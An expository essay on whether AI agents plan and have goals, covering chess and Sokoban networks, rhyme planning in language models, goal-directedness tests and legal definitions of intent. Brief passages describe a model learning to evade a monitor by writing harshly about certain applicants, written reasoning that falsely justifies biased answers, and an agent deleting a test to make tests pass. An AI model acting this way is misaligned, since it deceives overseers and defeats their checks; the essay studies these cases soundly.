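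Blockhead solves the fruitcake problem partly through its vision. Ginsberg had complained that Nils Nilsson solved the problem with sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. Blockhead's visual operations, such as finding a labelled block or moving a marker upwards, are less tailored to the task and would be useful for many others. However, its vision was partly simulated, because the program read the blocks' positions from its own data instead of interpreting an image.

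A short rule can also be wasteful or too narrow. If the robot has to stack A on B and B on C, and B starts on A with C beside them, the rule moves B to the table, then to C, and then puts A on top. A planner would save a move by putting B straight on C. The rule's narrowness is a more serious problem, for example if the baby keeps moving the same block. Ginsberg said he might then carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. A programmer can always add a line about babies, but someone has to think of it first. Ginsberg accepted that a robot can prepare for likely contingencies and that quick reactions without planning suit a video game, but he thought it had to "look, to think, and only then to leap" for anything else.

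A later paper, *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, notes that a universal plan that handles everything is trivial to construct if it may be either very large or very slow. A very large one can be a table, while a very slow one can run an ordinary planner in every situation and report the first step of the result, which is still planning. It is harder to build an agent that is both small and quick. The blocks rule is both only because blocks follow a simple pattern.

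### Chess without search

Ginsberg also gave chess as an example of a task that needs thought. A player can plan to attack the queen and work out the likely replies, whereas a universal plan must cover every reply. The right move may be different if one piece stands a square further along. For decades the strongest chess programs searched through possible continuations. Ruoss and colleagues reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that a neural network could play at grandmaster level without explicit search.

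They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a strong engine that uses search, evaluate every legal move in each position. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained networks with up to 270 million adjustable parameters to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, a network estimates how good each legal move is and plays the best one, much as the table learner compares 9 with 5.4. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and could solve puzzles with ratings up to 2867.

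Others soon improved on this. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same set-up with a different training method. On 10,000 puzzles, its network matched AlphaZero, a well-known chess program, when AlphaZero was allowed 400 simulated continuations per move. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) was designed for playing strength rather than to copy a search engine. In one difficult position, it found the only move that draws and correctly evaluated the position as a draw. BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, learned without evaluations from Stockfish, by a method in which a program plays against itself and searches as it does so. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4 plays at grandmaster level with the search removed, and won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

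In both cases, search contributed to the training. One could say that such a network does plan, but that its planning took place during training and outside the network. Schoppers defended universal plans in a similar way. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers 1989) describes a plan as a store of responses that an agent works out once and then reuses. This uses more memory but saves time. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg 1989) distinguishes plans that cover every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning.

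But remembering a result is different from planning, and unlike a recipe, the result may not even contain a plan. The evaluations that Ruoss and colleagues used rank moves without recording the continuations that make one move better than another. If the rules changed so that capturing the queen won the game, a programmer could reprogram a search-based chess engine to look for lines that capture the queen. The old evaluations would not help, just as the table learner's 9 did not help once the cheese was worthless.

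Still, the network plays well in positions that were not in its training data, so it must compute something about each new position rather than look up an evaluation. It might recognise thousands of patterns, such as an exposed king, or it might have learned to look a few moves ahead without anyone programming it to. We can't tell which from its rating, so researchers began to look inside networks of this kind.

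### Planning that nobody programmed

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC to play it. The network has no built-in world model or search, and it runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. It played very well, and Guez and colleagues, and later Taufeeque and colleagues, found that it did better with extra time to compute. We would expect this of a planner, but some other process might also benefit from more time.

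Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the agent. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict facts from the network's internal activity. For each square of the 8 by 8 board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Probes that read the agent's activity did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the agent's activity already contained information about its future moves.

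When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows generally formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several parts of a path grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and also backwards from the targets, much as Friston and colleagues' agent worked backwards from its intended state. Sometimes a path ran into an obstacle and the agent replaced it with a longer one. Making the agent stand still for its first five steps gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the predictions became more accurate during those rounds.

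The researchers then altered the arrows in levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. By adding to the activity at certain squares, they made the agent represent that it would never use the short route and would take the first step of the long one. The agent then completed the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which of its three layers they changed, compared with about 30 per cent after random changes of the same size. In a similar test with routes for a box, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent with the targeted changes and 4 to 32 per cent with random ones. The researchers had marked only the first step of the detour, so the agent must have worked out the rest itself.

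Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The altered arrows are strong evidence that their agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which it drops a bad route. The arrows appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra time, which adds some support. However, the network's layout matched the board square by square, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

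This also shows that "model-free" can describe how an agent learned without describing what it can do after training. Guez and colleagues gave the agent no model and trained it only on reward, but it learned to predict the results of its own moves. The table learner could never do this, because a table holds only its entries. Anyone arguing about what model-free learners can intend, as Ashton and Franklin do, therefore needs to specify which trained agent they mean.

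*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner and colleagues, examined an earlier Leela network without its search. They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to judge without thinking ahead. They mainly changed the network's activity at one square at a time and measured how much this affected its choice of move. According to the summary in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), changes at the squares where pieces would land later in the line had unusually large effects. So a square that matters only in two moves' time already influences the network's current move. Jenner and colleagues also disabled some of the components that carry information between squares, to test again whether the network relied on this information.

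They did not show that Leela searches, which for them would mean comparing different lines. Cruz (2025) went further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines, though this varies greatly from one position to another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the tests on puzzles whose solution the network seems to find and then lose. It argues that look-ahead still works in these puzzles but the network's learned preferences override it. On this account, the network can look ahead to the right move and still play another.

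### What a competent agent must contain

These networks might have learned to look ahead only because Sokoban and chess reward it so heavily. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents in general could do without it, as Brooks had hoped. They proved that any agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

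The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations and that the agent can see which one it is in. The agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, the rules never change, and there are at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If the best agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ = 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

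The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices and seeing what it picks. Suppose the path to the left is icy, and going left leads to the cheese room with probability 0.7. The agent has to try it ten times and may choose between two goals, arriving at most r times or arriving more than r times. With r = 6, an ideal agent chooses more than six arrivals, which has a probability of 0.65. With r = 7, it switches to at most seven, because more than seven arrivals has a probability of only 0.38. An observer can work out from this switch that the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without the agent ever having to state a probability.

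If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, and P̂ is the estimate an observer can extract from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, this gives the following largest possible errors.

| Longest goals (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 subgoals | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 subgoals | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 subgoals | 0.02 | 0.07 |

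Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on very long goals must therefore have a good model. The agent may still be ignorant of rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be almost 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues' first theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which only have to bring about a result with their very next action. A second theorem shows that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything useful about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best. The first theorem does not apply to the table learner either. The learner's rewards come several steps later, but it has only one goal, and the proof depends on giving an agent many different goals. Blockhead can copy any stack, but that is a single kind of task. Brooks's robots and Pengi also had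 a narrow range of goals, so their success is compatible with the theorem.

Real agents tend to be better at some goals than others, which violates the assumption that one δ covers every goal. Richens and colleagues tested their method on such an agent in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, but they still extracted a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agent mastered longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) accounts for this unevenness in the theory by giving a separate guarantee for each single step, such as going left at the start, based on how well the agent does at goals that test that step. It also uses short goals at which the agent does very well, instead of a loose standard over extremely long ones. Under this theory, an agent might have a reliable model of only the left half of the maze.

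The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but, as Richens and colleagues say themselves, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to choose. If an engineer wrote out a table of the best action for every combination of goal and history, an observer could extract the same probabilities from it, although the table would never predict anything. Judging by Ginsberg's count, probably nobody could build such a table for a complicated world, so a real agent that handles this range of goals must have a more compact method. Planning with a model is an obvious candidate, though the blocks rule was also compact, and it worked without prediction because its domain was so regular. Nobody has shown that only a planner could be both compact and competent at such varied goals.

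The difference matters particularly to a follower of Davidson. An agent could contain an accurate prediction that going left leads to cheese but go left because of something else, like the man who exercises only to please his wife. The theorem cannot rule this out, because it concerns only which actions the agent chooses. Finding out whether a prediction makes the agent act requires changing the prediction and seeing whether the action changes with it, as Bush and colleagues did with the arrows.

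## Goals and plans in language models

Researchers have also changed the internal activity of language models to see whether this changes their output. Language models are harder to classify than a chess network because they can plan both inside the network and in the text they write.

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an agent, some of the tokens are commands, such as "move left" or "run the tests", and the results come back as more text. The text so far determines the probabilities, so the model is a policy, and one might call it a reactive agent. A policy can still compute consequences before it responds, as the Sokoban network seems to, and what it computes for one token may prepare later ones. The model can also write a plan, such as "first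 find the function that reads the date", which becomes part of the text it responds to. When it then looks for that function, it is responding to a present situation that includes its own plan.

### A rhyme before the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of internal planning, because the rhyme comes last but a good line has to lead up to it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to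 the rhyme changed too.

The researchers also injected features for words that the model had not been planning to use, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, for example with "And all the world is wet and green". This is good evidence that the model can represent a goal and choose words that lead to it. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model does not always plan.

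Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and also to write earlier words that suit it (backward planning). They require these causal effects because a probe could probably read the next few numbers from the activity of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model needs no plan to continue the series. Similarly, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but this would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

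Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before it names the profession. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest model whose features they examined, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an" when the profession was "accountant". It had features for that word before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The models also chose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number they had to work out, as in "there is 1 dog left". Hanna and Ameisen cite this in reply to the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a stock phrase, since a stock phrase is much less plausible in the number sentences.

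The same models showed little sign of planning whole lines of verse. They seemed to begin the second line without preparing its ending, and to use the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the new lines led up to it no better than the old ones. With the final word removed and the rhyme features still changed, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original second line as after the one it had written under the change.

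Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, the first line ends in "wing" and a model continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed its internal activity towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to complete the rest. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it must have made that rhyme more likely.

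Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by altering its activity at the last word of the first line. But that is much like giving the model a different word to rhyme with, so it does not show that the model had determined anything about the second line before starting it. Intervening at the line break is more informative, but they found a pronounced effect there in only two sizes of Google's Gemma models.

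Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, took the activity at the line break of one poem and inserted it at the line break of another with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the second lines then had the inserted rhyme, though this estimate comes from only five pairs of poems. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, the same change had almost no effect, even though a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the line-break activity. Those models used the rhyme word itself whenever they needed the rhyme, rather than the activity at the line break.

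Language models show even less preparation of this kind in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui found that a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a prediction based only on how common each word is. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that in code, a sub-goal such as dividing a list into two halves is readable at the indentation, several tokens before the code that carries it out. The internal plans that researchers have found in language models therefore tend to be short, and whether a model has one depends on the task and the model.

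### Does the written plan cause the action?

A model solving a long problem can write down its intermediate steps, usually called its chain of thought. This text may be a plan in the sense of plan content, and anyone can read it. But a plan explains an action only if it helped cause that action, as Davidson said of reasons.

Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which Turpin and others biased models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote reasoning that justified the wrong answer, and a later study found similar behaviour in newer models trained to reason. Someone who read only the reasoning would think it had led to the answer, when the bias had influenced both. Maar and colleagues see this as another kind of planning, since the model must already be considering the answer before it writes a justification. They may be right, but the biasing cue remains in the text while the model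 writes. The cue could push each sentence a little towards the wrong answer without the model having settled on an answer at the start, just as the Qwen and Llama models could rhyme by looking back at earlier text.

Explanations that a model gives afterwards can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced two processes in the network, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, the model's answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned how people explain addition from human texts, separately from learning how to add.

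None of this shows that written reasoning does nothing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contained the whole course of its reasoning before it began to write. On simple tasks the activity sometimes contained a rough gist of what followed, but mostly it supported only the next step. If the model had no complete plan at the start, the written steps can't just be a transcript of one.

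The limits of internal planning support the same conclusion. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models on problems that they had to solve in a single pass through the network, without writing out intermediate steps. The models discovered strategies that looked several steps ahead, but far fewer than the 15 or more that even small models can manage when trained on easier problems as well as hard ones. When a problem needs more steps than a model can take in one pass, the model has to write some of them out, and its answer then depends on those written steps.

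Written reasoning is therefore most likely to cause an action when the model could not have chosen the action without it. An experimenter can test this directly by altering the written plan and checking whether the action changes to match, as the Sokoban agent's actions did when its arrows were altered. For example, if the experimenter changes only "turn left at the wall" to "turn right at the wall" and the model still turns left, the written instruction did not cause the turn.

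### A useless key

An agent that fails at a task may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be bad at the task, so judging from behaviour whether a model is pursuing a goal requires separating the two. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to measure goal-directedness relative to an agent's abilities. Suppose an agent finds a key in 80 per cent of attempts when that is its only task, and opens a door in 75 per cent of attempts when it already has the key. If it used both abilities fully, it should complete the combined task about 60 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.75). If it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, its ability at the separate steps does not explain the shortfall. The shortfall might still reflect an ability that the separate tests miss, such as keeping track of what to do next. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models is distinct from performance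 and carries over from one task to another.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with a search for maps and plans inside the model. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, was given the complete layout of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent was not just following a preference for one direction.

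In one version, the agent had to collect a key to get past a locked door. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them. Three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

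Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association when the task gives it no reason to pick one up. If so, the agent is like the driver who takes her usual turning on the evening she means to go to the pharmacy. But the agent may have picked up the key because it mistakenly believed it would need it. The action would then be sensible given that belief, like that of the students who kept pressing because they thought pressing still produced coins.

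The 67.3 per cent is harder to interpret than the 17 per cent, because the agent could pick up the key without taking a longer route. An agent with no preference between the routes should take each about half the time, so the key probably attracted this agent. Measuring the attraction would also require knowing how often the agent took the same route when the key was absent. Neither figure shows that the agent lacked the goal of reaching the square, just as a shopper who picks up a magazine on her way to the checkout still wants to pay and leave.

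The researchers next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity before it began to reason. The better kind of probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

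That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. With only four possible moves, some mistakes will fit the reconstructed map by chance. And if the agent were acting on that map, the map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. But 82.5 per cent of its moves were best on the map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues point out that the probe had to name a single square for the goal even though the model's own representation was blurred. Allowing several candidate squares raised the agreement, but it also made it easier for a move to count as correct.

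Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right in 41.5 per cent of cases using the activity before reasoning, and in 66.5 per cent using the activity after reasoning. Longer sequences were easier to read before reasoning, when the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would manage 0.1 per cent, although that is a low standard when many routes run straight for several squares. Accuracy in reading the map also fell after reasoning, from 75 to 60 per cent. One explanation is that the model no longer had to represent the map and the later moves in its activity, because it had worked out the next move and the rest was in the text.

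The experiment did not establish that any of these internal maps or plans caused the agent's moves. The researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from grids in which the agent or goal was elsewhere. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the move. Replacing every layer at the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) investigates a related gap between a model's internal estimates of how good its possible actions are and the action it takes. As its title suggests, a model may have such estimates without using them to choose.

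### How much to read into it

People are quick to attribute goals to anything that writes fluently. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this with seeing faces in clouds. People may still have the impression of a mind even when they know they are talking to a program. Freire and colleagues accept that "as-if" talk of goals can describe what a system does, but treat whether the system has intentions as a separate question.

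Tests of behaviour can mislead even careful observers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have worked out that this would get past the monitor, or acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow.

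To tell the two apart, they recommend changing what the model believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. One could test the grid agent similarly by telling it that picking up a key now loses it points. This would be a devaluation test, which a language model can take without experiencing the loss. Role-play adds a difficulty that doesn't arise with rats, since a model told to act as a ruthless trader may deceive only as part of the character.

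Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes scoring a system on five separate dimensions instead of seeking a single verdict. His minimal kind of goal-directedness follows Dennett and requires only that attributing goals to the system helps us predict or understand it. A higher score requires goal-directed control, in which the system represents the value of outcomes separately from the effects of its actions. His criteria give roughly these results for the table learner and the agent in the grid.

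| Dimension | What raises the score | Table learner | Agent in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Choosing by the separately represented worth of outcomes | Minimal | Minimal, perhaps higher |
| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt, and relying on what one has learned | Moderate | Mixed, since it needs a prompt but has learned a great deal |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | Low, in a simulated maze | Low, in a simulated grid |
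| Planning | Pursuing a goal through connected decisions over a long time | Minimal | Higher, at least with written reasoning |
| Acting for reasons | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and reject them | None | Disputed |

Dung uses "planning" broadly enough that the table learner gets a minimal score for it, because it has learned to value a step that leads to a later reward, although it never works out what the step will lead to. He says that language models cannot act on the world because they only produce text, but he makes an exception for augmented models. An agent whose text includes commands falls under this exception, so it scores higher on efficacy, though its other scores need not change. Dung doesn't specify which scores an agent needs before we should call its actions intentional. He says only that beliefs together with the ability to reflect on one's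 reasons are enough, and he leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify.

### Where the five positions come down

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to repair a program. The agent writes a list of steps and makes a change, then runs the tests and finds that the change has broken something else. It revises the list and continues until every test passes.

Dennett's view handles this case most easily. On that view, the agent has the goal of repairing the program because assuming so predicts which files it will open and what it will do when a test fails. However, an agent that wanted only to make the tests pass would behave in the same way until it had the chance to delete a test it could not satisfy, so before then we may not be able to tell from its behaviour which goal it has.

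On views that trace purpose to training, whether a language model has goals depends on how it learned. Engineers first train the model to predict the next token in existing texts, correcting it towards the token that came next. On Butlin's account, this resembles AlexNet's training and does not make the model an agent. If they then train it by reinforcement learning on whether its program repairs work, earlier steps are reinforced when they lead to later success, and the model can qualify as an agent. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may also create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier outputs. Two systems that repair programs equally well could therefore differ in whether they have goals at all.

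For Anscombe's followers, the agent's ability to answer "Why?" supports calling its actions intentional. If asked why it is opening a file, it can say that it is looking for the function that reads the date so that it can repair the program. Its false account of how it adds is not a serious objection, since people cannot describe how their brains add either, and Anscombe's question is about what the agent is doing and for what purpose. The reasoning that justifies a biased answer is a more serious problem, because the model gives the wrong reason for what it did. An answer to "Why?" matters only if the agent would have acted differently had the answer been different. Philosophers of skilled coping would look less at what the agent says than at how it responds when a test fails, though their examples all involve people whose lives include much besides the task.

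Davidson denied that rats have beliefs because they cannot interpret speech. A language model at least appears to interpret it, so his followers need another reason to exclude the agent. They would ask whether it represents the repaired program as its goal and its changes as a means to that goal, and whether these representations cause the changes. The rhyme experiments show that something like this can happen over a single line of verse. The instruction to repair the program clearly affects what an agent does on a longer task. Nobody has shown in the grid experiments that a separate representation of the goal combines with a belief about how to reach it, as Heyes and Dickinson required of the rat.

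The planning theorists would agree that the agent plans, at least if its written steps guide what it does, but Bratman also requires commitment. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* draws on him for its tests of whether a model settles on a sub-goal before acting and keeps to it while carrying it out. A sub-goal that appears a few tokens early is a modest example. A written list lasts much longer, but only because the program keeps it in the text, which it would do whether or not the agent was committed to it. To test for commitment, one could offer the agent a slightly better way to do the third step after it has finished the second. If it reconsiders the whole repair every time, it is more like the planner in the maze. If it usually carries on, but stops when the new information is important enough, it is doing what Bratman thought intentions are for.

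## What the answer changes for responsibility and moral status

If the agent repairing a program wipes a customer's records along the way, someone will want to know whether it did so on purpose. Courts have long had to answer this question about people, and they do not use planning as the test. Suppose a man meets an old enemy by chance, picks up a bottle and beats him to death. If he meant to kill, he killed intentionally even though he planned nothing, and in England this is murder. Many American states reserve the gravest degree of murder largely for premeditated killings. They treat a sudden killing like this one as less serious, but still as intentional.

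Planning a crime, even in every detail, is also not enough to make someone guilty of attempting it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) points out that under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory".

### The ladder of fault

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, distinguishes four levels of fault. The table illustrates each with a driver who has hit a cyclist.

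| Level | The driver's state of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hitting him is her conscious object | She swerves in order to hit him |
| Knowledge | She is aware that she is practically certain to hit him | He is blocking the only way through, and she drives on because she wants to get home |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She overtakes him on a blind bend, aware that she may hit him |
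| Negligence | She is unaware of the risk but ought to be aware of it | She is thinking about tomorrow's meeting and doesn't look |

None of these levels requires a plan. The top three do require the driver to have some idea of what her action may bring about, and purpose comes close to the combination of belief and desire that Heyes and Dickinson looked for in rats. Purpose doesn't require the result to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits his target, has still killed on purpose. A person also intends the means to her end. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

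English lawyers call knowledge of a practically certain side effect "oblique intent", and it can meet the intent requirement for murder. For example, a man who blows up an airliner for the insurance money may not care whether the passengers die, but he knows they will if his plan works.

Automatism is a defence for people whose bodies move without their control, for example during a seizure. List contrasts a premeditated crime with harm done by a sleepwalker, which judges do not attribute to the person's free will. The driver's habitual turn falls between these cases. The Model Penal Code does not count reflexes, convulsions or movements during sleep as voluntary acts, but it includes movements that result from a person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver had killed two people after the monotony of a motorway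 supposedly left him "driving without awareness". The English Court of Appeal held that automatism requires a total loss of voluntary control. A driver who hits a cyclist while making a habitual turn could therefore hardly claim automatism, and she may well be negligent.

Suppose an engineer uses a trained table, with its learning switched off, to steer a warehouse cart, and the cart runs over a worker's foot. The table has no conscious object and no awareness of risk, which rules out the top three levels. Negligence doesn't require awareness, but it does require a standard for what the agent should have noticed. Ashton asks whether that standard should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. Neither helps much, because the table cannot notice anything it has no entry for. Automatism doesn't fit either, because the cart is moving as it always does and has not lost control. It seems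 better to leave the cart off the ladder and ask what the engineer and the owner knew.

The Singapore Court of Appeal did something similar in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about trades that computer programs had made at roughly 250 times the market price. One party argued that the contracts were void because the other had known of its mistake. The judges reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's when he wrote his program, months before the trades. This reasoning is harder to apply to a system that learned its behaviour, since its programmer may have had no idea what it would do.

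### Definitions of intent for algorithms

Ashton and Franklin argued that model-free learners can have intent, but four years earlier Ashton had proposed a legal definition that is harder for such learners to meet. Under that definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees by its own estimate that its action can cause the result, and aims at the result. The aim can be explicit, or it can be implicit if the agent could have done something less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, implicit aims cover too much. The driver could have walked home, which would not have worn down her tyres, so she would count as directly intending to wear them down.

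Ashton also requires the agent to have its own causal model, which the table learner lacks. The learner does better on his requirement that the agent have plans, because he counts any sequence of actions as a plan if it is predictable before it begins, and he says that model-free learners plan implicitly. This sense of "plan" is weaker than any of the three usual ones, since someone other than the agent can do the predicting. He also suggests that an algorithm with a fixed policy is arguably committed to its future actions, although a fixed table, unlike Bratman's planners, cannot reconsider anything.

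In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention using an agent's probabilities and utilities. Under their definition, an agent intends an action if it had at least one alternative and expected none of its alternatives to be better. A person having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, and so does not intend the seizure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the same of Davidson's climber at the moment his grip loosens.

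Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Suppose Louis wants to kill Rufus to get an inheritance, and plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will be sitting. He would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, so he intends only Rufus's death. But if he wants both dead, either death may be reason enough to plant the bomb, and the simple test then implies that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together give him his reason to plant it.

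Their measure of blame does not require intention. It multiplies how much an alternative would have lowered the chance of harm by a factor that allows for the alternative's extra cost:

blame = (reduction in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N

The number N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action, determines how much the extra cost of a safer action reduces the agent's blame. If a driver could have lowered the chance of hitting a cyclist from 0.3 to 0.1 by taking a route that cost her 2 more, and N = 10, her blame is 0.2 × 8/10, or 0.16. The probabilities can be the ones the agent should have assigned, so a drunk driver cannot excuse himself by saying that he felt safe. An analyst could calculate blame for the warehouse cart in the same way, but we don't blame the cart, so the formula must presuppose an agent that could have known better.

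The definition of intention uses the agent's own probabilities but does not specify how the agent must store them. An analyst who follows Dennett could infer them from the agent's behaviour, so only the analyst would need an explicit model.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this approach. On its definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good as the one the agent chose. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the payout is worth 10 to him and the garage 3, burning the garage is worth 7 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were certain to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is more than burning it, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's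 car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

This calculation uses Bob's own model of the situation. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. In this version, only the observer needs an explicit model. The two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to such guarantees and departs from its new policy only when it gains by doing so.

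One of their tests uses the video game CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level still ran to the end when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did not run to the end when a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

We can do the same in the maze by putting a second piece of cheese in the water room. Going right is now worth 0.9 × (10 + 6), or 14.4, and the planner switches to the right as soon as we tell it about the new cheese. By this test, it had been going left for the cheese. A table learner with its learning switched off keeps going left, and so does a greedy learner that is still learning. If the learner sometimes explored, it would eventually switch, so the test result would depend on how long we waited.

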